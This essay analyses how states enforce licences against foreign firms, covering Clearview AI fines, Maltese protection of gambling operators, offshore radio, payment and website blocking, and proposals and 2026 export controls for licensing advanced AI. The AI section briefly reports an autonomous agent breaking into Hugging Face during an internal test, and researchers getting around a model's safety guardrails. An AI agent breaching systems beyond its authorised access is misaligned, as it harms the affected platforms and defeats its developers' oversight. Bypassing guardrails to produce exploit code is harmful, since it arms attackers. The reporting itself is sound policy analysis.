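- The exclusion that Clearview relied on covers activities that EU member states have kept under their own control. It does not cover a private company just because its clients are foreign governments.
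- A company can monitor people's behaviour without a human watching them. Automatically collecting and sorting data so that somebody can build a profile later may be enough.
- The law also covers a company whose work is related to monitoring that its clients carry out.

Clearview got permission to appeal in December 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025), and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the grounds using a court document from Privacy International, a charity that supports the Commissioner. Clearview again disputes that it monitors anyone, that its work is related to its clients' monitoring in the way the law requires, and that the law covers services to foreign states. According to the charity, Clearview must lose the whole appeal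 if the judges find that it monitors people itself.

If the Commissioner wins, the case will return to the First-tier Tribunal, which will decide whether the fine and the accompanying order were justified. If the tribunal upholds the fine, the Commissioner will still have to collect it from a company in the United States.

The order may matter more to Clearview than the fine. It requires the company to stop collecting data on people in the UK and to delete what it has. Clearview says complying would put it out of business, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026).

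Clearview made a similar argument in Canada. In 2021, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop collecting residents' images and delete the ones it held. The company replied that it had no connection to the province and could not separate residents' pictures from everyone else's. The province's Court of Appeal rejected Clearview's case on 18 February 2026. *Beyond BC* (Feltrin, 2026) explains that collecting residents' data can be enough of a connection even after a company has stopped doing business in the province. The court also pointed out that Clearview had already restricted its collection and searches for Illinois after a lawsuit there (Biometric Update, *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law*).

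Illinois is in Clearview's home country, where courts can reach its money. In June 2024 the company agreed to settle a group of American privacy lawsuits in a deal that lawyers valued at more than $50 million. The claimants would have received a stake in the company instead of cash, largely because Clearview could not afford a large payment. A federal appeals court has since vacated the settlement because a representative of the nationwide class should have agreed to it first, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. Clearview may therefore avoid paying partly because it has little money, and even if American courts enforced a European court order, it might recover only part of the €100 million.

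Clearview's success in ignoring fines may not carry over to other AI companies. Clearview's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that all 236 of its clients work in law enforcement, the military or national security. A developer with millions of paying users in Europe would have far more to lose by ignoring a European regulator.

### Private claims against unlicensed casinos

A country can get around the rule against collecting foreign fines by letting private individuals sue. In Austria and Germany, a contract with an unlicensed gambling website can be void, and a player can then sue to recover lost stakes. Because the claim is civil, courts elsewhere in the EU must normally enforce the judgment under the Brussels I bis Regulation.

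Many of the gambling websites have only a Maltese licence, so players win in their home courts and then take the judgments to Malta for enforcement. PressGiochi's *Lo scudo maltese è illegale, ma respinge il primo attacco della Cge* (2026) reports that some companies buy players' claims and sue the operators themselves, and that by some estimates the operators could have to repay nearly €1 billion. A single regulator would struggle to win that much in fines abroad.

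National law determines whether players have such a claim. The Dutch Supreme Court held on 3 July 2026 that a gambling contract is not void merely because the operator lacked a Dutch licence. Mondaq's *Dutch Supreme Court Closes One Door On Gambling Player Claims* (2026) explains that the Dutch legislation set administrative and criminal penalties but did not mention the validity of contracts. Players can still sue on other grounds, such as tort. A legislature that wants customers to help enforce a licence therefore has to give them a clear right to recover their money.

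Malta changed its law in June 2023 to protect its licensees. Article 56A of the Gaming Act, often called Bill 55, requires Maltese courts to refuse to enforce certain foreign judgments as a matter of public policy. According to PressGiochi's *Gioco online, AG UE Emiliou* (2026), the rule applies when a judgment upholds a claim against a Maltese-licensed operator because its services were unlawful in another EU country, but those services were lawful under Maltese law.

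Gerhard Posch has been trying to collect a judgment in Malta since 2022. In May 2021 an Austrian court ordered the Malta-registered company behind the PokerStars website to repay him €40,536, plus interest and costs. A Maltese court initially granted an order to seize the company's money, but the company sued to stop him. In February 2025 a Maltese judge ruled that Austria's gambling monopoly disproportionately restricted the freedom to provide services, so enforcing the judgment would be contrary to Maltese public policy. The Legal 500's *Malta’s Court Of Appeal Refers Gaming Judgment Enforcement Questions To The CJEU* (2026) reports that on 26 October 2026 the Maltese Court of Appeal paused the case and sent seven questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Some concern Article 56A, and others ask how far a Maltese court may review Austrian law.

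Another Maltese court refused to enforce an Austrian judgment for about €488,000, although the case had begun before Article 56A existed. Mondaq's *Article 56A In Action* adds that Maltese courts had earlier declined to apply the provision in cases under a different EU regulation, which has no public-policy exception. An agreement between states to enforce each other's judgments is therefore much weaker if each can decide what its own public policy requires.

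The European Commission began infringement proceedings against Malta on 18 June 2025. Malta replied that September, according to PressGiochi's *McGrath (Ce): “In corso analisi dei documenti forniti da Malta* (2026). In March 2026 the Commission said that it could not give a date for finishing. The Court of Justice, after two advisory opinions on related cases in 2025, issued four relevant rulings in 2026:

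- In *Wunner*, on 15 January, it held that players can rely on their own country's law when they sue the directors of an unlicensed foreign operator in tort.
- In C-440/23, in April, it held that a country can restrict online gambling by operators licensed elsewhere in the EU and can allow players to reclaim their losses.
- In *Mr Green*, on 21 May, it held that national courts can take Article 56A into account when they decide whether a creditor urgently needs an order to freeze a debtor's bank accounts in another EU country.
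- In C-683/24, on 19 November, it refused to answer an Austrian court's questions about whether Article 56A was lawful.

The last case concerned whether a lawyer had negligently advised a company that funded players' claims. Advocate General Emiliou, who advised the Court of Justice, argued in April that the Austrian court could decide this without knowing whether Article 56A was valid. He added that, if the Court reached that question, it should find the provision manifestly incompatible with EU law. A court cannot normally refuse another member state's judgment just because it thinks the judgment is legally wrong. His opinion is not binding, and EU-Infothek's *Bill 55 Urteil des EuGH lässt zentrale Rechtsfrage weiter offen* (2026) notes that the Court's ruling leaves the validity of Article 56A undecided.

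Malta has protected its licensees for more than three years with a law that may well be invalid. Some players will give up in that time or settle for less than a court awarded them. The operators will have gained from the delay even if the Court of Justice rules against Malta.

### The home state's side

According to Micallef Grimaud and Formosa (2026), in *Malta's Gaming Sector*, Malta has more than 300 licensed gambling operators, and its regulator does not regard Article 56A as a blanket ban on foreign judgments. Malta argues more broadly that these companies are licensed and regulated, and that EU law gives them a right to offer their services in other member states. On this view, Austria is protecting its own monopoly, and a Maltese court that enforced an Austrian judgment would help Austria undermine a valid Maltese licence. Maltese judges have also objected that players can reclaim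 their losses while keeping their winnings.

The last objection is reasonable on grounds of fairness, but it matters less for enforcement. If operators must repay players' losses and cannot recover winnings, taking bets without a local licence is bad business, which is what the enforcing state wants. The Court of Justice's ruling in C-440/23 also makes it hard to argue that a licence from one EU country overrides every other country's restrictions.

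Antigua and Barbuda licensed online betting companies in the 1990s, and many of their customers were Americans. Jay Cohen, an American and a founder of one of the companies, went home to fight charges of illegally taking bets by telephone and internet. A jury convicted him in 2000, and he received a 21-month prison sentence. In 2003 Antigua filed a WTO complaint against the United States, in a case known as *US–Gambling* (DS285).

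Antigua argued that the United States had promised to open its market for recreational services to foreign companies, and that these services included gambling. The WTO's Appellate Body agreed in April 2005 and treated the American ban on remote gambling as a quota of zero. It accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic companies alike, because the Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

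The United States did not open its market, and in 2007 a WTO panel found that it had not complied. Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. Arbitrators allowed $21 million a year, mainly because they assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only its market for remote betting on horse races. Tariffs on American goods would have hurt Antigua's own consumers, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights instead. Antigua could, for example, have licensed local businesses to sell American films without paying the copyright owners, up to the annual limit.

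WTO members gave Antigua the final authorisation in January 2013, which it does not appear to have used. By then the United States had announced that it would withdraw its promise on gambling, and had offered several larger trading partners better access to other service markets in return. Britain had to make a major promise to the Holy Roman Emperor to get the Ostend Company closed, but Antigua had very little that the United States needed.

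The Appellate Body's reasoning is still a useful way to test claims of protectionism. If a state bans an activity for everyone, its stated concern about harm is more believable than if it lets domestic companies continue it. Austria's monopoly looks suspicious by this standard. But a single supplier may be easier to supervise and less likely to advertise heavily, so a monopoly does not prove that protecting it was the goal.

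### What an enforcing state can still reach

An uncooperative home state can protect only what is inside its borders, and a company may have money in foreign banks, customers in the enforcing state, and managers who want to travel. Under the *Mr Green* ruling, a player who cannot collect in Malta can try to freeze the operator's accounts in another EU country. *Wunner* helps players pursue claims against managers. A Maltese lawyer, Dr Cassar, told iGaming Capital that directors could be liable under Austrian law, and that Article 56A would matter only when somebody tried to enforce the judgment in Malta. A director's property in Austria would therefore be at risk.

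Criminal charges put more pressure on managers. Extradition treaties usually require that both countries treat the conduct as a crime, so a home state that licensed a business will rarely extradite its managers. But managers lose this protection when they travel. In July 2006 American agents arrested David Carruthers, the chief executive of the online betting company BetOnSports, while he was changing planes in Texas between Britain and Costa Rica. He later pleaded guilty and received a 33-month prison sentence.

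European campaigners are trying this approach against Clearview. On 28 October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) notes that Austrian law could expose executives to personal liability, including jail. The Dutch authority had also said it wanted to hold Clearview's management personally liable, according to Biometric Update. Neither step would let European authorities arrest anyone in the United States, but the managers might have to avoid travelling to Europe.

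The United States had much more success with two cryptocurrency exchanges, BitMEX and Binance. BitMEX was incorporated in the Seychelles and let customers bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged its three founders and an early employee with failing to maintain the required controls against money laundering. The same day, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sued the company for operating an unregistered trading platform. Agents arrested one founder, Samuel Reed, in Massachusetts. The other two, Arthur Hayes and Benjamin Delo, surrendered the following year.

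BitMEX settled with the CFTC and the Treasury's financial crimes agency for $100 million in August 2021. The founders pleaded guilty in 2022 and agreed to pay $10 million each, and none went to prison. The company pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge fined it another $100 million in January 2025.

Binance was the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange and claimed to have no headquarters. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. In November 2023 Binance nevertheless pleaded guilty to operating an unlicensed money-transmitting business, failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering and violating American sanctions. It agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Zhao flew to Seattle to plead guilty to a charge over the money-laundering controls, resigned as chief executive and agreed to pay a $50 million fine.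 A judge later sentenced him to four months in prison.

Neither exchange explained publicly how it weighed its options, but their situations suggest why they settled, whereas Clearview did not pay its European fines. Both had served large numbers of American customers, and both needed banks and trading firms that could not risk trouble with the American government. Hayes and Reed were also American citizens. Zhao could have stayed in the Emirates, but he would have risked arrest whenever he travelled, and his company would have remained under threat.

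The settlements also let both exchanges stay in business. Binance could afford $4.3 billion, and it could continue to serve customers elsewhere under new controls and outside monitors. Clearview says the British deletion order would destroy it, so by its own account it has nothing to gain by complying. A regulator is more likely to get cooperation from a foreign company if the company can still make money lawfully afterwards.

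A later government in the enforcing state can undo even a successful prosecution. President Donald Trump pardoned BitMEX and its founders in March 2025 and Zhao that October. Foreign executives who expect a friendlier government in a few years may now be more willing to stay away and wait.

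## Enforcement through suppliers, payment firms and internet providers

A state that cannot reach an unlicensed competitor may still be able to reach the businesses that the competitor depends on. An offshore casino needs a firm to process its customers' payments, and a foreign website needs internet providers to connect it to its visitors. If these intermediaries have offices and money in the enforcing state, its courts can give them orders and punish them for disobeying, even if the competitor's home state refuses to help.

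### When an intermediary will refuse to help

The deterrence formula applies to intermediaries too. Suppose a card company would earn $1 million a year by processing payments for an unlicensed casino and has a 10% chance of paying a $50 million penalty for it. The expected penalty is $5 million, so the card company should refuse. The card company can also pay the full $50 million, whereas a penalty that large might exceed the casino's reachable assets.

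But the casino can offer the card company more money. If the casino makes $40 million a year from those payments, it could pay the card company $6 million and both would gain. An intermediary will reliably refuse only if its expected penalty is larger than the most the competitor can afford to pay. This is usually true of a major bank, which could lose its own licence. A small payment firm that works only for unlicensed casinos has no other business to protect, so it may accept the customers that the bank turned away.

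The method therefore works best when there are few intermediaries and the competitor has no ready substitute for them. When Congress decided to act against online gambling in 2006, there were about 2,300 offshore gambling sites (Mark, 2006, *Gambling Sites Folding U.S. Hand*). Congress found that gamblers funded their bets mainly through cards, wire transfers and other payment systems, and a few large card networks were easier to regulate than thousands of foreign websites. Advanced AI chips also come from very few companies, whereas food and fuel are available in any port.

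Pressure can reduce unlicensed trade even when substitutes exist, because the substitutes usually cost more. A competitor that earns 30 on each sale will earn 15 if it has to switch to a payment firm that charges 15 more. Competitors whose margins are too thin to cover the extra charge will close, while the most profitable ones will pay it and continue.

### Supplies and advertising for offshore radio

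In the mid-1960s the BBC had a legal monopoly on radio broadcasting in Britain and played little pop music. Radio Caroline and its imitators broadcast pop from ships and sold advertising. *Shutting down pop stations*, by the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, puts their number at more than a dozen, just outside the three-mile limit of British territorial waters at the time. It says their audiences far exceeded those of the BBC's music programmes.

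Britain had little power over foreign ships on the high seas, so Parliament acted against the people the offshore stations depended on. The *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967* banned broadcasting from British-registered ships anywhere. On a foreign ship on the high seas, operating the transmitter was an offence only for British subjects and certain others with British status.

The Act then made it an offence to help a station if the helper knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that it was broadcasting. The offence covered providing a ship, repairing a transmitter, recruiting crew, and carrying people or goods to the station. It also covered supplying anything for the "sustentation or comfort" of the people on board, so selling them bread could be an offence. There were exceptions for shipwrecks and medical emergencies.

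The law also made it an offence to supply records for broadcast, appear on a station as an announcer, publish its programme times or buy advertising on it. If a broadcast implied that a company had paid for an entertainment, the law treated the company as an advertiser unless it could prove it had not paid. The maximum penalty was two years in prison and an unlimited fine, and company directors could be personally liable.

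These rules covered anyone who acted in the United Kingdom, in its territorial waters or on a British ship, as well as British subjects on the high seas. Somebody in Britain who arranged for a foreigner to supply a station from abroad also committed an offence, but a Dutch grocer who took an order directly from the ship did not. The Act treated advertising as taking place wherever people could hear the broadcast, so a French company that advertised to British listeners could break British law without leaving France. Britain could punish the company only if it had people or property within reach.

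Radio London, Radio Scotland, Radio 270 and every other station except Radio Caroline had closed by the end of 14 August 1967. Caroline moved its office and supply line to the Netherlands, which had no equivalent law, so Dutch companies could still supply it. But it lost most of its British advertisers. In March 1968 the Dutch company that serviced its two ships towed them to port over unpaid bills, which the Act had probably left Caroline too poor to pay.

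Caroline returned in 1972 and broadcast from the sea, with interruptions, until 1990. Laws in other countries gradually left stations with fewer places to operate from. Ireland passed its *Broadcasting (Offences) Act, 1968* a year after Britain's, and the Netherlands followed in 1974.

The BBC launched a pop station, Radio 1, in September 1967. It probably made it harder for new offshore stations to find listeners, though it cannot explain the closures in August. States can stop unlicensed supply more easily when customers can get something similar from a lawful supplier.

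### Blocking payments to gambling websites

From 2003, before Congress passed a law covering banks and card companies, the US Department of Justice pressed card issuers to refuse gambling payments (Laffey, 2008, *Risky Business*). Citibank and American Express withdrew, and gamblers switched to "e-wallets", online accounts that they could fill from a card or bank account and use to pay a casino. The department also warned media companies about gambling advertisements. Google and Yahoo stopped accepting them, but some other companies ignored the warning.

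Meanwhile, the gambling companies grew large and respectable. Worldwide revenue from online gambling was $13 billion in 2005, about half of it from the United States. Between 2001 and 2006, according to Laffey, 14 companies connected with the American market listed their shares in London. The largest, PartyGaming, reached a value of nearly £5 billion, more than that of British Airways.

Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act (UIGEA) on 30 September 2006. Its text, in the United States Code's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2015), includes a finding that traditional law enforcement was often inadequate against gambling that crosses borders. The Act works through two main provisions:

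- A gambling business may not knowingly accept card payments, bank transfers or cheques for unlawful online bets.
- Regulators must require payment systems to set up procedures to identify and block these payments, for example by using the codes that travel with a card payment.

The Act relies on other federal law, and on the law of the state where the gambler places the bet or the business receives it, to determine which bets are unlawful. A bank may therefore have to refuse a payment from one state that it could accept from another. The Act excludes some domestic gambling, including bets that a state has authorised within its own borders and fantasy sports contests that meet certain conditions. Antigua had already complained to the World Trade Organization about the different treatment of domestic and foreign companies.

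The Act led companies to leave the American market before regulators had written any rules. PartyGaming announced its withdrawal before markets opened on the following Monday, and Gambling and the Law's *PartyPoker bets 105 million on return to U.S* reports that every other publicly traded company followed. By the site's estimate, the industry lost $8 billion in stock market value in one day. The payment processor FirePay stopped taking American bets when President George W. Bush signed the Act on 13 October.

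Rose (2006), an American law professor, found the reaction surprising because he thought the Act should have added little to an operator's legal worries. Laffey's explanation is that the listed companies could no longer tell investors that the law was uncertain, and that serving Americans was now incompatible with a London listing. American agents had also arrested executives of two listed companies that summer. The companies had used their listings to win customers' trust and sell shares, and now had a great deal to lose.

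Privately owned companies had less to lose and stayed. Laffey reports that American traffic to gambling websites fell by 27% in the month after the Act. By June 2007, however, many Americans were using PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and UltimateBet, all private. New payment firms replaced those that had left. Laffey also considered cheques a large gap. Although the Act forbids gambling businesses to accept them, it lets regulators exempt payments that banks cannot practically identify, and Americans were writing 40 billion cheques a year.

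These figures do not show how much Americans gambled online after 2006. The 27% fall covers one month and counts visits, not money, and the increase at three websites could have come entirely from customers of the companies that left. The business clearly moved to less open companies. Unlike private firms in tax havens, listed firms had to publish accounts and explain their risks to shareholders. Laffey concludes that prohibition does not work and that the United States should license online gambling instead.

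The Washington gaming lawyer Behnam Dayanim similarly says in Batt (2021) that the Act did not "even substantially diminish" illegal online gambling. According to Batt, offshore gambling continued largely uninterrupted until 15 April 2011, which poker players call Black Friday. On that day American prosecutors announced charges against the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker and seized the companies' web addresses. They alleged that the companies had disguised gambling payments to get them past the banks. All three stopped offering real-money games to Americans.

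The payment rules still contributed to this result, because they gave prosecutors a federal crime to charge and drove the companies to hide their payments, which led to bank fraud accusations. But banks could not end the trade alone, and the American government also had to pursue the operators.

### How much of the market licensed operators keep

Most European countries license online gambling, and their regulators judge success partly by the channelisation rate, which is the share of gambling that takes place at licensed sites. The rate can be very different depending on whether a country counts customers or the money they spend. If 90 gamblers lose €100 each at licensed sites and 10 heavy gamblers lose €900 each at unlicensed ones, licensed sites have 90% of the customers but only half the spending.

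In 2025 the Dutch regulator estimated that about nine in ten online gamblers used licensed sites, but that these sites took only about half of the money. Sweden's regulator put the licensed share of its market at about 85% for 2024, below the government's target of 90%. The two countries calculate their rates differently, so these figures are a poor basis for comparing their enforcement.

Regulators know fairly precisely what licensed companies earn, because these companies file tax returns, but they have to estimate what unlicensed ones earn. Surveys miss people who will not admit to using an unlicensed site or do not realise that they use one. Web traffic data avoid this problem, but they count visits, so a researcher still has to assume how much each visitor spends. If licensed sites earn €600 million, their share of total revenue is 75% if unlicensed sites earn €200 million, but only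 50% if unlicensed sites earn €600 million.

The people making the estimates may also have an interest in the result. A licensed casino that wants lower taxes has a reason to prefer a low estimate, while a regulator may prefer a high one. In Sweden, the betting company ATG has published estimates based on web traffic that are lower than the regulator's.

Taxes lower the rate by letting unlicensed companies offer better terms. Suppose a licensed casino keeps €5 of every €100 that customers stake and pays 38% of that in gambling tax, close to the Dutch rate in 2026, leaving it €3.10. An unlicensed casino that pays no tax can earn as much by keeping only €3.10, and return the other €1.90 to customers through better odds or bonuses. If a payment block costs the unlicensed casino less than €1.90 per €100 staked, it can still offer the better deal.

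Limits on products and spending have a more concentrated effect. A gambler who reaches a deposit limit at a licensed site can stop or continue at a site that ignores the limit. Heavy gamblers are the most likely to reach the limit, so a lot of money can move even if only a few of them leave. The Netherlands introduced checks on large deposits in October 2024 and raised its gambling tax three months later, so the two effects are hard to separate.

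A lower channelisation rate does not always mean the policy has failed. Suppose gamblers lose €90 million at licensed sites and €10 million at unlicensed ones, and a new limit changes these amounts to €64 million and €16 million. The rate falls from 90% to 80%, but total losses fall by €20 million. A regulator that wants to reduce harm might accept this, although the people who moved may be the ones most in need of protection.

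### Blocking one website or many

An internet provider can block a website for its customers by refusing to look up the site's address. People can still reach the site from another country or through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be somewhere else. The site's owners can also open a copy at a new address. A block therefore works only if it is inconvenient enough to change what people do.

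*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of blocking in Britain. Courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more piracy sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The study used data from a company that pays people to let it record their web browsing.

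The blocks applied to nearly everyone at once, which left no unaffected group to compare, so Danaher and colleagues measured how often each person had visited the blocked sites in the three months before a block. Somebody who had visited them 50 times a month lost much more than somebody who had visited once. If heavy users' behaviour then changed more than light users' did, the block had probably caused the difference. For 2014 they had data on 24,620 individuals. For the earlier rounds they had only averages for ten groups of users, so those results are less precise.

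A later working paper by Danaher, Sivan, Smith and Telang applied a similar method to India and Brazil. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports its results, which have not been through peer review. The two papers' findings were:

| Country and date | Sites blocked | Visits to paid legal sites | Visits to other piracy sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2012 | 1 | No lasting increase | Increased |
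| Britain, 2013 | 19 | Up 8% | Fell at some types of site |
| Britain, 2014 | 53 | Up 7% to 12% | Fell |
| India, 2019 | 380 | Up 8.1% | No significant increase |
| India, 2020 | 173 | Up 3.1% | No significant increase |
| Brazil, 2021 | 174 | Up 5.2% | Increased |

Blocking The Pirate Bay alone mostly sent its users to other piracy sites or VPNs. Earlier research also found no lasting drop in piracy after the site was blocked in the Netherlands. When authorities shut down Kino.to, a popular German site that linked to pirated videos, new linking sites replaced it. The videos were still online elsewhere, so people only needed new links to them.

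Blocking many sites at once seems to work better because finding a trustworthy replacement takes time. Danaher and colleagues doubted that large rounds of blocks work instead by frightening people away from piracy in general. In 2013, visits fell at "cyberlockers", which store pirated files, but not at unblocked torrent sites, which help users download files from each other. Fear should have reduced visits to both. Some of the blocked sites had linked to files on cyberlockers, so blocking them made those files harder to find.

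This is plausible, though the evidence from torrent sites is weak. Heavy users of the blocked sites were already turning to other torrent sites before the 2013 blocks began, perhaps because they had heard about the court case.

In 2014, the blocks cut visits to the blocked sites by 88% but increased use of paid services only modestly. The average affected user visited paid streaming sites 2.37 times a month afterwards, and the researchers attribute between 0.155 and 0.253 of those visits to the blocks, or about one extra visit every four to six months. They also estimate that the blocks brought in 44,000 to 60,000 new subscribers a month across Great Britain, if their sample was representative.

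Each British study followed users for only three months after the blocks, and users may later find replacements for the blocked sites. TorrentFreak mentions an Italian study of more than two dozen sites that supports earlier evidence that this happens. The research centre behind both papers by Danaher and his co-authors receives money from the Motion Picture Association, which campaigns for blocking. The researchers say they work independently, and they published their unfavourable result on the blocking of The Pirate Bay.

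Removing pirated files appears to work better than blocking access to them. After American authorities shut down Megaupload, a cyberlocker with an enormous collection of files, digital revenues from Hollywood films rose by 6.5% to 8.5%. The shutdown also disabled other sites' links to those files. But it required control over the servers and help from other countries, and states that turn to internet providers usually lack these.

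### The cost to lawful businesses

A block can also affect websites that have done nothing wrong, because many sites can share a single numerical internet address. Blocking a site by its name leaves the others available, but if a provider blocks the shared address, they all become unreachable.

From February 2025, people in Spain could not reach many lawful websites during football matches because the sites shared internet addresses with pirated streams. A Barcelona court had allowed LaLiga, the Spanish football league, to have internet providers block addresses that carried pirated matches. Some of these addresses belonged to Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects websites for a very large number of customers. Cloudflare and RootedCON, a cybersecurity group, asked the court to cancel its decision, but it refused in March 2025 because they had not proved that they had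 suffered harm. LaLiga blamed Cloudflare for shielding the pirates.

In January 2026 Italy's communications regulator fined Cloudflare more than €14 million for failing to block piracy sites through its public address look-up service, which people can use instead of their internet provider's. Cloudflare said it would challenge the fine and threatened to remove its servers from Italian cities. An intermediary with many lawful customers has more to lose from a penalty, but its departure would also hurt the country that punishes it.

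Balbontin (2025), in *Blocking Access to Foreign Pirate Sites*, argues for an American blocking law and claims that experience elsewhere shows no harm to lawful commerce or free expression. According to Piracy Monitor's *Do the economic costs of site blocking outweigh the costs of piracy?*, a report that Cloudflare sponsored in July 2025 argues the opposite, warning that network blocks can impose immediate costs on legitimate services unrelated to the targeted content. Cloudflare has an interest in this conclusion, but the Spanish blocks are a clear counterexample to Balbontin's claim. They do not show that blocking by name causes similar damage.

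Banks can also block lawful payments by mistake. Under UIGEA, a bank is not liable for blocking a payment it reasonably believed to be unlawful, but regulators can act against a bank that lets unlawful payments through. The bank's safest choice is therefore to refuse a doubtful payment. A lawful business may then lose a sale and have no claim against anyone.

Because this harm falls on other people, a licence holder or regulator has little reason to limit its requests for blocks. Pressure on intermediaries also reduced offshore broadcasting, gambling and piracy but rarely ended them. One remedy would be to make whoever requests a block compensate the lawful businesses it cuts off. LaLiga might then have checked how many other websites shared an address before asking providers to block it.

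## Licences for advanced AI: existing powers, proposals and whom they reach

To license advanced AI, a legislature first has to decide which activity needs the licence. This is harder than for casinos, where the activity is taking bets, because AI involves many steps, from assembling the chips to answering a customer's question. The choice affects how easily a regulator can notice an unlicensed competitor and what it can do about it.

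### What a licence could attach to

A law could require a licence for:

- the developer, in the way that a bank needs a licence before it takes deposits;
- a training run that uses more than a set amount of training compute;
- the release of a finished model, in the way that a drug company needs approval for each medicine;
- access to a model by certain users, such as foreign nationals.

A regulator that licenses developers can make a powerful threat, because it can close a company's whole business over one dangerous model. A licence for training runs lets the regulator act before such a model exists, but a run takes place inside a data centre and produces nothing the public can see. Releases are much easier to notice, since a developer usually wants customers to hear about its new model.

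A licence required only for release does not cover an unreleased model that the developer tests or uses internally. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released.

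A licence requirement that applies only to access by certain users is the most selective kind, but the developer has to know who its users are. Most AI companies ask for an email address and a payment card, neither of which proves a customer's nationality.

### The 2023 proposals

Most of the well-known licensing proposals followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety rules.

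*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed a more gradual approach. Governments would develop safety standards for the most capable models and require developers to register and report on their work, so that regulators could anticipate new developments. A regulator would then enforce the standards, possibly by requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps also to develop one. The paper warned that a badly designed scheme could slow innovation and let large companies capture the regulator.

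In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an American AI law. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep its licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. A later Senate bill, in the 2023–24 Congress, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, chips and cloud computing.

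None of these proposals became law. They set out the conditions of a licence in much more detail than what would happen to a developer who never applied for one. For foreign competitors, Blumenthal and Hawley mainly proposed using export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. This could slow those competitors down, but it would not bring them into the licensing system.

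### The American export controls of June 2026

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for AI companies to work with the government on releasing frontier models. The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

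Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which imposes an export-licence requirement on one named company. An export licence is government permission to provide a controlled item, or access to it, to a foreign place or person. The letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched publicly three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

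Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. An American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safety guardrails. Anyone who bypassed the guardrails could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

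Anthropic received the US government's letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. The rule applied to foreign users, but Anthropic could not separate them from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

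The government relaxed the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it sent a second letter allowing certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under the original requirement until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the restrictions eighteen days after imposing them.

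Before launching its own new model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The government cleared a broad release in early July. In August the government reportedly finished the voluntary framework the June order had called for, but did not publish it.

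### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, though no law creates one. The think tank says the government decides what standards a new model must meet, who may use it early and when the company may release it to the public. It also argues that OpenAI agreed to a limited launch because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

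The administration says publicly that the system is voluntary. It can point to the June order's wording, and based the letter on existing export-control powers rather than a new power to approve models. In September, Trump and six technology executives also signed a voluntary accord that relies largely on internal and external auditors, and he has encouraged "self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

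Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access, because the letter prohibited it from doing so without one. No comparable order prevented OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6, though a launch would have risked a similar letter from Commerce. The government's request was hard to refuse because that threat was believable. A threat that reliably stops companies from releasing models without permission has much the same effect as a licence requirement.

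It is harder to show from the cases of two companies in one summer that a permanent system now exists. The government retreated quickly, which fits its account of an emergency measure against a specific security flaw. A clearer test would come if a developer released a powerful model without consulting the government first.

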